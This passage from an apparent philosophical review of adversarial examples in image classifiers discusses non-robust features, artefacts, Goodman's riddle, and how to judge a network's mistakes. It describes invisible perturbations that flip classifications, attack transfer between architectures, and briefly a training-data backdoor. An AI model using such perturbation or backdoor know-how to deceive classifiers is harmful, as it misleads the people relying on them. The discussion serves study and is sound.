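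The results on damaged images do not show that the correlation itself fails elsewhere, because blur can erase a fine pattern even if that pattern was a reliable sign. Testing whether a pattern that indicates a disease in one hospital's images also indicates it in another's requires undamaged images from the second hospital. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on artificial damage and that independently collected images would be informative. They also did not train any network to cope with such damage, which might have narrowed the gap. They do show that a network that relies on fine patterns can do badly when those patterns change, even though the image still contains coarser evidence, which the adversarially trained networks could use and the ordinary ones largely did not.

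### Misleading detail in unaltered photographs

Informative features sometimes mislead even in unaltered images, as the pattern did for ten of the 100 unaltered dogs. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of ordinary networks' errors in their ImageNet comparison to such features. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0 per cent of the photographs, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 4.3 per cent. If non-robust features were responsible for all of these cases, they would help about 2.3 times as often as they mislead. The researchers repeated the comparison with 17 adversarially trained networks of several architectures. The share that only the ordinary network got right ranged from 7.6 to 21.0 per cent and grew as the training protected against larger perturbations, while the share that only the adversarially trained network got right stayed between 3.1 and 5.3 per cent.

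It is unclear how much of this is ordinary disagreement. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights will also be right on somewhat different photographs, and Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison between two ordinary networks. If each of two such networks were right on 4 per cent of all photographs while the other was wrong, the 4.3 per cent share would need no special explanation. The gap between the two shares adds no further information, because it necessarily equals the difference in overall accuracy, here 76.2 per cent against 70.4.

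The filtering test was meant to show that fine detail caused the ordinary network's errors. After filtering, the network correctly classified 31.8 per cent of the photographs that only the other network had got right. But the researchers had selected these photographs because the ordinary network got every one wrong, so any change in its answers could only improve its score. On photographs that only the ordinary network had got right, where its score could only fall, stronger filtering reduced it to 23.7 per cent. Photographs that both networks had got right make a better comparison, and the milder filter lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on these only to 85.1 per cent. This suggests that the networks disagree on photographs where the answer could easily go either way, whatever the reason.

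In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues found further evidence for this by cropping 2 per cent from the edges of each photograph and enlarging the rest to the original size. This removed 738 photographs from the group of 2,140 that only the adversarially trained network got right, and added 873 others. Such a small crop does not target any particular detail, yet it removed about a third of the group, roughly the proportion that filtering had corrected. The groups also depended heavily on the networks, so whatever misleads a network is not a property of the photograph alone. For two different architectures, the photographs in both groups were usually less than 15 per cent of those in either.

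In the grafting test, fine detail from one photograph almost never carried its wrong label over to another. The procedure itself was not the cause, because photographs that were taken apart and reassembled kept the wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detail misleads only in combination with the picture it came from. But they grafted it onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly, which probably contained strong evidence for the right label. The grafted detail could have raised the probability the network gave to the wrong label without making it the top answer, just as the pattern in the worked example raised the chance of a cat from one in 1,000 to nine in 1,000. The test would have missed this because it counted only changes of answer.

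### Facts that experts had not seen

Medical images show that patterns people cannot see can carry information about the world. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks could predict a patient's sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 and estimate age to within about three and a quarter years. An AUC of 0.97 means that a randomly chosen man's photograph has a 97% chance of getting a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's, compared with 50% for guessing. Eye doctors had not thought that these photographs revealed a patient's sex.

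Later researchers identified some of what the networks might be using. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to suggest differences between male and female eyes, then tested the suggestions and confirmed five. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker. The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without expertise. According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), both groups identified the sex correctly about 50 per cent of the time before the training and about 66 per cent afterwards.

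That is well short of what networks achieve, so either people apply the signs imperfectly or there are more signs to find. Measurement helps somewhat. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical model that reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults using only features doctors already knew how to measure, such as the course of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it.

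The strength of the information also varies with the patients. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, obtained an AUC of 0.80 for predicting sex from the same type of photograph in a mixed clinical population. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British population study. The network was less accurate on photographs from an eye hospital, and on eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision. But disease need not weaken the signal. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports good results in people with retinal damage from diabetes, and suggests that the damage itself may differ between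 the sexes. The photographs carry information about sex in all these groups, but the same sign does not make a given sex equally probable in each.

X-rays are a more puzzling case, because nobody has identified the signs of race that networks detect in them. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists had generally assumed such images do not reveal. On chest X-rays the networks reached AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99. More importantly here, networks trained on one of three large collections still scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the other two. This makes it unlikely that the networks relied on the habits of a single hospital. The work on damaged images lacks this kind of test.

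Gichoya and colleagues tested whether known characteristics of the patients could explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include most of the bone, made little difference. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained a network on data with diseases equally distributed between the groups. Disease may therefore contribute, but the researchers argue from their other results that it is not the main source. The signal did not come from any one part of the body, and a ninth of the image was usually enough. Networks also succeeded on images stripped of everything but fine detail, which the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

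The paper stresses that self-reported race is a social category, not a biological one. An X-ray machine cannot record it directly, so the network must be responding to something physical or technical that correlates with it. The network's success across collections suggests that it isn't relying on peculiarities of one site, but doesn't rule out that staff at many hospitals take or process images differently depending on the patient's race. The image can carry correlational information about a patient's reported race whether the signal comes from the patient's body or from how the image was made.

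These cases show that networks can use true regularities that experts have overlooked, but not that non-robust features are such regularities, because a pattern that people fail to notice need not be one that a small perturbation can reverse. The total length of the blood vessels in an eye is a large-scale property that people can judge once they know to look for it, and shifting each intensity by a few steps would probably not turn a typically male value into a typically female one. Gichoya and colleagues tested the signal in X-rays against noise and blur. It weakened but survived, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 under noise and 0.64 to 0.72 under blur. But random damage is much milder than a worst-case perturbation of the same size, as the average of the hundred weak features illustrates, so the signs of race in X-rays might be robust or just as easy to reverse as that average.

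## Whether the features are artefacts of the network

A pattern could correlate with cats across many photographs and still owe its form to the way a network processes images. Buckner calls such patterns artefacts, and offers them as a third option besides random noise and what Ilyas and colleagues call "the inherent geometry of the data". An artefact is a systematic pattern that an instrument or a processing method produces when it interacts with the world. Unlike noise, it recurs under the same conditions, so it can be an excellent predictor. But people who do not know how it arises are likely to misread it.

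### Artefacts with a known origin

The pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes. If the horn sounds at 400 hertz and the train moves at a tenth of the speed of sound, a listener beside the track hears about 444 hertz as it approaches and 364 as it leaves. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself had changed, but someone who knows about this Doppler effect can work out the train's speed from the two pitches. Buckner mentions that weather forecasters estimate speeds this way.

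His second example comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves of different frequencies, which is called a Fourier series. The method works badly where the signal jumps. If a signal alternates between −1 and 1, the sum of its first five waves overshoots after each upward jump and peaks at about 1.18, a twentieth of a cycle after the jump. With 125 waves, the peak comes only a five-hundredth of a cycle after the jump but is still about 1.18. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, therefore shows where the jump is more and more precisely as engineers add waves, but its peak stays about 18 per cent too high however many they add.

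The third example is the faint checkerboard pattern in pictures generated by early neural networks. Such a network enlarges a coarse image by laying down small overlapping patches. If each patch is three pixels wide and the network places one every two pixels, the pixels along any row alternate between lying under one patch and lying under two, and this uneven overlap can show up as a grid. After researchers traced the pattern to the spacing of the patches and how that spacing interacted with the data, they could predict where it would appear and replace the operation that caused it.

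Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide a small window across the image. If the window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls into two windows and tends to have more influence on the scores. A perturbation that turns "dog" into "cat" could then partly follow a grid unrelated to either animal.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* adds a case from Buckner's own experience. When he cycled through one forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had no such auras anywhere else in the country, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, although nobody would call the arc a property of the forest.

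If non-robust features turned out to be artefacts, the second step of the four-step argument would still hold. An artefact that goes with cats would carry information about cats, just as the aura carries correlational information about the forest. But we would have to give up the idea that the network has learned something about what cats look like, since nobody learns what a forest looks like from the aura's jagged arc.

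### Whose artefact, and for what purpose

Photographs pass through at least two instruments, the camera and the network. The traces of camera settings and file compression that Ramos and colleagues recovered from visual encoders are artefacts of photography, but they are present in the pixels, so any other network could detect them too. Ilyas and colleagues could therefore be right that non-robust features come from the data, even if some of those features reflect how the photographs were made more than what they show.

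The word "artefact" is also hard to define. People often use it for an unwanted pattern that processing introduces, but by that definition the same pattern can be an artefact for one purpose and not for another. Buckner imagines engineers using a Fourier series on recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The overshoot may help them measure how fast the heart beats, because it can sharpen the boundaries between phases of the beat. But relying on the overshoot's height to measure voltage when calibrating a pacemaker could be a serious mistake. The preprint also gives the example of lens flares in the 2009 *Star Trek* film. They come from light scattering in a lens, but the director wanted them there, so by this definition they would not be artefacts.

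It seems better to define artefacts by their origin and to ask separately whether they are welcome. The overshoot comes from adding up a limited number of waves, and whether the engineer wants the pulse or the voltage changes only the risk of using it. Similarly, a company that sorts photographs from a single source may be happy with any pattern that predicts its labels, but a zoologist who wants to know how cats differ from dogs has to find out where the pattern comes from.

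### Green and grue

Buckner connects the question of which features to trust with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and we expect the next one to be green. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some chosen future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after the date will be blue. Past observations fit both generalisations equally well, yet nobody takes the second seriously. Goodman called properties like green *projectible*, meaning that we may reasonably extend their past regularities to new cases. The riddle is to explain what makes a property projectible.

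The definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not only because we start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", so that a thing is bleen if someone examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". They would then object that our word mentions a date, as we might object to "grue". Goodman concluded that we favour green because it is entrenched in our habits of classifying and predicting, which may be a historical accident.

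Appealing to simplicity meets the same difficulty. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, observes that anyone can pack all the assumptions of a theory into one new symbol, Ξ, and write the theory as Ξ = 0. If simplicity means having few assumptions, all theories are then equally simple. Scorzato proposes requiring that a theory also name quantities that people can measure directly, with an ordinary margin of error. Artificial quantities like Ξ cannot be measured this way. He acknowledges that seventy years of work have not produced a solution that most philosophers accept.

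Machine learning has a version of this problem. A pattern that predicts "cat" throughout a collection of photographs may go with cats everywhere, or only in photographs that people gathered and shrank in the same way. Like green and grue, both hypotheses fit everything examined so far, but unlike grue, the second is a realistic possibility.

Buckner compares grue to Goh's containments, which mix a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. He thinks we may treat containments as unwanted artefacts because a better feature can always replace them. The comparison is loose, because dropping the useless part of a containment improves prediction on photographs we already have, whereas every emerald examined so far fits grue as well as green.

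### A sense of similarity fitted to the world

W. V. Quine offered an answer in 1969 that many philosophers of science took up. According to Quine, green things strike us as similar to one another and grue things do not because evolution shaped our perception. Ancestors who responded to properties that reliably mattered survived and had children. Our inborn sense of similarity therefore gives us some reason, though not a conclusive one, to expect the properties it picks out to keep behaving as they have.

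Quine's argument gives us no reason to trust features that we cannot perceive. An attacker chooses perturbations that change the network's answer but not ours, so they alter features that evolution did not fit us to notice. The argument gives us no reason to distrust these features either, because many real things were of no use to our ancestors.

Quine thought that science would eventually stop depending on our inborn sense of similarity. A mature science would "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal" and keep whichever properties serve its best-confirmed theories. Zoologists already class whales with mammals, although a whale looks more like a fish. Buckner suggests that Quine would probably have welcomed features people cannot see if they allowed better prediction and control. His example, which he admits is speculative, is protein folding. When the neural network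 AlphaFold first entered a competition to predict protein shapes, it beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins, and later work suggested that networks may do this by using complex patterns spread across the whole molecule. Laboratories can check the predictions by measuring a protein's shape, whether or not anyone finds the patterns natural.

A pattern may be real even if only some observers can detect it. People normally have three types of colour receptor, while many birds have four, and plumage that looks dull to us can contain an area that stands out sharply to a bird. A mating display may depend on this contrast, in which case dismissing it as an artefact of birds' eyes would leave us unable to explain why the display works.

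The comparison with birds helps the defenders of non-robust features only up to a point. Birds' colour vision evolved in a world where plumage mattered to survival and reproduction, so Quine's argument applies to their sense of similarity as much as to ours. A network's training also keeps what succeeds, but success means labelling one collection of pictures correctly. Ancestors who relied on a coincidence found in only one valley would have suffered for it in the next, whereas ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for relying on a coincidence that runs through the whole collection.

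### Comparing networks

Buckner proposes to look for artefacts by triangulation, a method borrowed from sociology. Sociologists study people with interviews, surveys and other methods, none of them fully trustworthy. If several quite different methods lead to the same answer, it is less likely that any one of them produced it. In the same way, researchers could train many networks of different designs on the same images. A feature that turns up in many of them is less likely to be an artefact.

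As Buckner says, it is hard to know what to vary. Suppose an artefact has a one in five chance of arising in any given design. If three designs have independent weaknesses, the chance that all three share the artefact is one in 125. But if the cause is something they have in common, such as the spacing of their windows, the chance remains one in five, and their agreement adds no evidence that the feature is not an artefact.

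The score in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* compares a network only with copies that differ in their starting weights. The method relies on earlier findings that such copies learn very similar boundaries between classes, and the paper takes this as a sign that they use the same predictive features. But the copies would also share any artefact of their common design.

Changing the architecture is a stricter test. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures by how well attacks on one worked on another. Using a different architecture changed this similarity more than using different starting weights or training settings. Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks still transfer between architectures, which is evidence that the networks respond to something in the images. How strong this evidence is depends on how alike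 the networks are.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compared networks from two families of architecture, trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, by measuring how far changes that one network ignores are also ignored by another. Agreement was high within one of the families after ordinary training, and high even between families after adversarial training. Robust features seem to pass the test of triangulation more easily, as one would expect if architecture matters most for fine patterns.

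The photographs on which fine detail seems to mislead a network also depend on the network. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, these photographs mostly differed between architectures. The overlap rose to between 40 and 47 per cent when only the strength of the adversarial training changed, partly because the ordinary network was then the same each time. Still, if all networks used the same fine patterns, one would expect more overlap.

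### Changing the training method

All these networks learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, varied the training method too. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under many ways of learning, as the features that people use do. Besides ordinary training with labels, they chose three methods that work without them:

- In *contrastive* learning, a network sees two altered versions of each picture, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar internal descriptions while keeping those of other pictures apart.
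- In *masked image modelling*, it sees a picture with parts hidden and learns to fill them in.
- A *diffusion* model learns to restore pictures that someone has covered with random noise.

Li and colleagues made two sets of images by the method Ilyas and colleagues used for their robustified dataset. They matched one set to an adversarially trained network, to capture robust features, and the other to an ordinary network, to capture non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with each of the four methods, then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal descriptions and tested it on ordinary photographs.

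They divided each accuracy by what the same method achieves when it learns from the original photographs, so a score of 1 means that nothing is lost. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* gives these scores for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
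|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

When networks learned with labels, non-robust features were about as useful on CIFAR-10 as robust ones. Without labels, the non-robust features lost half or more of their usefulness, and on Tiny-ImageNet they lost nearly all of it. Li and colleagues rate a feature by its worst score, which on CIFAR-10 is 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features.

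They also found that attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. By the standard of triangulation, this counts against the view that the features are in the images for any learner to find.

The scores may have another explanation. In the non-robust set, each picture shows one thing but is labelled as another, and only a faint perturbation connects the picture to its label. Learning the perturbation greatly lowers the error of a network trained on those labels, but it hardly lowers the error of a network trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, because the differences are so faint. Contrastive learning trains a network to ignore any differences that cropping or recolouring a picture produces. These methods may therefore have missed a pattern that was there.

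Taking the lowest score makes this problem worse, because each additional method can lower the rating but never raise it. A single method that cannot detect a pattern is enough to make the pattern count as unreal. Sociologists who triangulate do not reject a finding because one of their methods was unsuited to detecting it.

A further experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. They extracted non-robust features from a network trained by contrastive learning and trained new networks on them. A new contrastive network then labelled 41.8 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, but one trained with labels got only 22.2 per cent right. Training with labels is good at picking up faint patterns, as the 0.914 in the table shows, so the second network should have done better if both methods relied on the same patterns. The two methods seem to rely on largely different ones,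 although 22.2 per cent is still about twice the rate expected from guessing.

The difference between methods is not absolute either. Li and colleagues attacked a contrastive network that classified 78.5 per cent of photographs correctly. An attack aimed at its classifications reduced accuracy to 0.8 per cent, while one aimed at its original training goal reduced it only to 70.3. But when they removed the random crops and some extra layers from the calculation of the second attack, accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent, and with a simpler goal it fell to 33.2. Some of the poor transfer therefore comes from how they calculated the attack, not from the features.

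Li and colleagues support their conclusion by comparing non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training pictures so that a network learns to associate it with a label. They point out that a backdoor is also useful for classification, though it carries no information about the things in the pictures. But a backdoor predicts labels only where someone has added it, whereas non-robust features predict the labels of unaltered photographs. Those photographs must therefore contain something that a network can respond to. The experiments do support the claim that the training method helps determine which of the available patterns a network uses.

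Later researchers have mostly taken the result as a limit on the earlier theory. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) cites it as a reason to doubt that an account developed for training with labels extends to other methods. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a different task, in which classifiers had only to decide whether a picture showed a drone. They repeated the random-label experiment with three networks, and at the largest size limit none of the new networks did better than chance on the original pictures. They conclude that training sometimes produces features that are neither robust nor useful. However, this limit let each intensity change by half its full range, about 32 times the usual 4/255, and people could probably see a change that large. The new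 networks did better with smaller limits, so the study is weak evidence about perturbations like the one in the running case.

### Intervening on the pattern

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests another test. If a pattern belongs to what we are studying, changing the pattern should change what we are studying. The aura fails this test because medicine that stops it does not change the forest. The patterns a network finds in proteins would pass if chemists could make a protein fold differently by acting on them. According to the preprint, this may be too much to require of every science. It is clearly too much for photographs, since editing a picture of a cat does not change the cat.

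Researchers could also intervene on how the photographs are made, by photographing cats and dogs with the same camera, in the same rooms, and saving the files with the same settings. If the pattern still distinguished the animals, it would not be an artefact of how people usually photograph them, but it would be if it disappeared when the researchers changed only the camera. Such a study would not rule out that the network gives the pattern its form, but it would show whether the animals or the way they are photographed give rise to it.

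### Whether a theory of artefacts must solve the riddle

Buckner ultimately wants a theory of networks' artefacts that would list the kinds of feature networks learn and say which design choices produce them. HLRS's *The strangest error*, a blog post from the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, argues that there can be no such theory. Such a theory would have to predict, without anyone running a network, which artefacts that network will rely on. But only the trained network has picked out these patterns, and there is no reason to expect another method to pick out exactly the same ones. A theory that did so would amount to a general principle of sound induction, and there is no such principle if Goodman's riddle has no solution.

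Explaining the known artefacts did not require anything so ambitious. Mathematicians can prove that a sum of waves overshoots at a jump, and by how much, without any view on which signals occur in nature or which properties are projectible. An engineer can calculate the uneven overlap behind the checkerboards from the width and spacing of the patches before training begins. Each explanation concerns one instrument and assumes that it will go on working as it has, as all engineering does. If Goodman's riddle ruled out a theory of networks' artefacts because of that assumption, it would also rule out the theory of lens flares.

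Scorzato similarly observes that a scientist can always rescue a favoured theory by supposing that the equipment malfunctioned on a particular day. Such explanations are endless and can be hard to settle, but they do not stop research. Scorzato still thinks philosophers should identify the assumptions scientists rely on when they dismiss these explanations.

The objection has some force against a more ambitious theory. The overshoot and the checkerboards follow largely from fixed features of a design, whereas a classifier's weights also depend on its training images. We may learn from the design what kinds of artefact to expect, but not which of them a particular network will have. HLRS also doubts that the work would ever end, since a new artefact may develop wherever someone removes an old one. Even a complete account of where a pattern comes from does not guarantee that it will keep predicting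 "cat" in new photographs, though it does give us ordinary reasons to think it will or won't. If the pattern comes from a camera's compression settings, for instance, we should expect it to fail when the camera changes.

The beginnings of such a theory exist for classifiers. Gorton and Lewis describe interference in which faint signs of other things add up to a "cat" score because of where the network stores them. This is an artefact in Buckner's sense. In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues predicted the direction of successful perturbations quite accurately using only the overlaps between stored features. They could do this because they knew how those networks stored their features. Nobody yet knows this in comparable detail for a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs.

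## Mistakes judged by labels, objects and purposes

The third step of the argument is that the answer "cat" is no malfunction, because the network treats the altered photograph just as it treats ordinary ones. The answer can still be wrong, just as a working kitchen scale shows the wrong weight if someone rests a finger on the pan. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) describes an error as a deviation from some standard. People who know nothing about the inside of the network can apply at least four standards to its answer.

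### Four standards for one answer

One standard is the label that annotators, who label images for training and testing, would give the altered photograph. Another is the animal that was in front of the camera. The annotators would say "dog" and the animal was a dog, so "cat" is wrong by both standards.

A third standard is average loss. Loss is the measure of error that training lowers, and average loss is its mean over the population of images that the training examples come from. This standard applies to whole networks, so a single answer hardly affects it. If a network classifies 9,530 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, adding the misclassified altered dog lowers its accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. On ordinary photographs alone, the more vulnerable network can even do better, as it did in the CIFAR-10 comparison of ordinary and adversarial training described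 earlier. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) remarks that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning rather than a bug, meaning that some errors are normal for any statistical method.

The last standard is the purpose the system was built for. If a network labels a dog as a cat, a rescue organisation searching photographs for lost dogs misses that dog, however good the network's average accuracy. A website that only wants to keep pictures of animals and reject pictures of furniture is unaffected. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a mistake as an output that causes unintended harm the system did not know about. By that definition, calling a dog a cat is a mistake only if it causes harm.

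A system can serve its purpose better while being wrong more often. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes an imaginary bank that trains a system to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. The bank then retrains it using how much money each prediction cost, instead of whether the prediction was right. Suppose the old system wrongly approved two loans that lost 100,000 each, and the new one wrongly approves ten that lose 2,000 each. The new system makes five times as many errors, but the bank's losses fall from 200,000 to 20,000.

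The next table compares the four standards on other photographs. Its last column assumes that the network's job is to find lost dogs.

| Photograph | Network's answer | Annotators' label | Animal photographed | Average loss | Finding lost dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, altered invisibly | "cat" | Wrong | Wrong | Hardly affected | Missed dog |
| Wolf that annotators label "dog" | "dog" | Right | Wrong | Counts as right | False alarm |
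| Dog, edited until people see a cat | "dog" | Wrong | Right | Hardly affected | Dog found |
| Cat, altered invisibly | "fox" | Wrong | Wrong | Hardly affected | No harm |

In the wolf example, average loss measures how well the network's answers match the annotators' labels, so a network that correctly answered "wolf" would be penalised. Rathkopf objects to a similar standard for generative AI in science, which produces new data such as protein structures or weather maps. Some researchers count an output as an error if it is too unlike the training data. He replies that scientists want to know about proteins and weather rather than about the training data, and that a real discovery may also be unlike earlier data.

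Rathkopf adds that what counts as an error depends partly on how people read the output. Computer-generated pictures of cats misrepresent if viewers take them for photographs of particular animals, but viewers who know a computer made them can still learn from them what cats look like. Similarly, the label "cat" is false if users take it as a report on the animal photographed. It might be true as a report that the pixels contain patterns common in photographs of cats, but few people would want a classifier to report that.

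### Categories fixed by facts and by responses

Whether annotators can all be wrong depends on the category. An animal is a dog because of facts about it, such as its ancestry. If everyone who sees a photograph of a wolf says "dog", everyone is wrong, and a genetic test could prove it. But a basset hound looks sad if people generally find that it does, whatever the animal feels. One annotator might be careless or have an unusual reaction, but no further fact could prove all the annotators wrong.

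For a category fixed by facts, annotators' labels are only evidence of the correct answer. Without training, doctors guessed patients' sex from retinal photographs no better than chance, although the patients' records contained the correct answers. *L-WISE* (2024) used adversarially trained networks to strengthen the signs of the correct category in photographs, and people recognised the pictures more accurately as the permitted change grew. Their accuracy could improve only because their original answers did not determine the correct category.

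If a category is defined by people's responses, the annotators' shared reaction makes the label correct, so an alteration that changes nobody's reaction cannot change the correct label. The altered photograph is still sad because it looks as sad to people as the original did. It also still shows a dog, but because editing a file does not change the animal's ancestry.

When facts determine an image's category, an invisible alteration can sometimes change that category. If the network's task were to detect edited photographs, the perturbation would change the correct answer from "unedited" to "edited", even though no one could see a difference. So we can't conclude in general that a label should stay the same because people see no change.

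### Whether a small change keeps the label

Researchers who measure robustness usually assume that an altered image should keep its original label. They attack thousands of images and count a model's answer as wrong if it differs from that label, without anyone looking at the results. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) describes how researchers can either ask people whether each altered image still shows the stated object, or limit the size of the change and accept that a few labels will be wrong.

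Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that roughly 10 per cent of all attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels. A network that answered exactly as people do would therefore score about 90 per cent on this test. Their best network scored 74 per cent, which is 26 points below a perfect score but about 16 points below people.

Larger perturbations can affect people's judgements much more. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports an experiment in which people saw altered photographs for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had an overall length of up to 30. Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 30 changes each intensity by about 20 of its 255 steps. At that size, perturbations made with an adversarially trained network led people to choose a different category about 90 per cent of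 the time. Those made with an ordinary network had hardly any effect. The assumption is therefore safe in the running case, which uses an ordinary network and a smaller limit.

The animal that was photographed stays the same even when people change their answer. The phrase "true label" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean either what people now see or which animal was photographed.

A single size limit also suits some images better than others. A change that doesn't affect the label of a clear photograph of a dog might change a blurred animal's label from "dog" to "wolf". *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) argues that the permitted change should vary with the surrounding data, so that researchers can separate justified changes in a model's answer from unjustified ones.

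A limit that always matched people's labels would be very hard to find. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) consider a measure of distance by which every picture is closer to all the pictures people give the same label than to any picture they label differently. With this measure and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new picture by finding the nearest example, so constructing the measure is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people.

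### When people see a change and the network does not

A network can also give the same answer when the answer should change. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made images that look completely different to people but get exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 labels from an ImageNet network. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which does not train a network to use all the evidence in an image once a few features predict the label well.

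The image changes in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) and the later paper by Tramèr and colleagues were large, but they stayed within size limits that others had used to test networks on handwritten digits. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a "3" into what people read as a "5", but networks trained to resist perturbations still classified it as a "3".

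Tramèr and colleagues made such images with a program that looked for a similar digit of another class, shifted and rotated it to fit, and changed the original towards it. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. When each pixel's intensity could change by up to 40 per cent of the full range, the program changed how people read 37 per cent of the digits, and hand editing changed how they read 88 per cent.

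They tried these digits on a network with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87 per cent of test digits, no change within this limit could alter its correct answer. The network's answers matched the original labels for 96 per cent of the program's 100 digits, but matched people's new labels for only 63 per cent. On the 50 digits edited by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep its answer, and people thought the answer should change for many of these digits.

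Keeping a classifier's answer constant is a poor goal on its own, because a useless classifier can meet it. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that no perturbation can change the answer of a classifier that gives the same answer to every image.

All these papers treat people's labels as the truth. This is reasonable for digits, which people write for other people to read. If readers agree that a mark is a "5", it hardly matters that it began as a "3", so the network's "3" is a mistake. Relying on people's labels is less clearly reasonable for photographs of animals. If someone edits a photograph of a dog until everyone sees a cat, and the network still answers "dog", its answer differs from the annotators' label but correctly identifies the animal that was photographed. That answer would be useful to a rescue organisation trying to identify the animal.

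Other edits make it unclear what the picture is of. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. The total change to the image was no larger than that made by random noise too faint for people to see. Someone sorting pictures by what they show would want the answer "pineapple", while someone investigating what the photographer had seen would want "goldfinch". Human perception therefore sets the standard for some tasks but not all.

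The reverse case also helps show what the mistake was in the original one. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) explain that the same image can count as either kind of failure, depending on what we compare it with. If we compare the altered image with the original photograph of the dog, the network changed its answer when it should have kept it. If we compare it with a photograph of a cat, the network kept the answer "cat" when it should have changed it. Judged by the annotators' label or the animal pictured, "cat" is wrong because the picture shows a dog, not because a small change produced a different answer.

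Tests outside image recognition make a similar distinction. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) checks whether AI models keep their answer to a legal case when irrelevant details change and revise it when a legally important fact changes. Whether a change is important depends on the law, not on how noticeable the change is.

### Strange error

Some mistakes by networks are easy to understand, such as taking a husky for a wolf, but many are not. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, think that this difference affects how far we should trust a network. They call an error strange if it is both subtle and radical. An error is subtle if it results from a change to the input that people cannot notice or would consider irrelevant, and radical if people who knew the truth would find it badly wrong.

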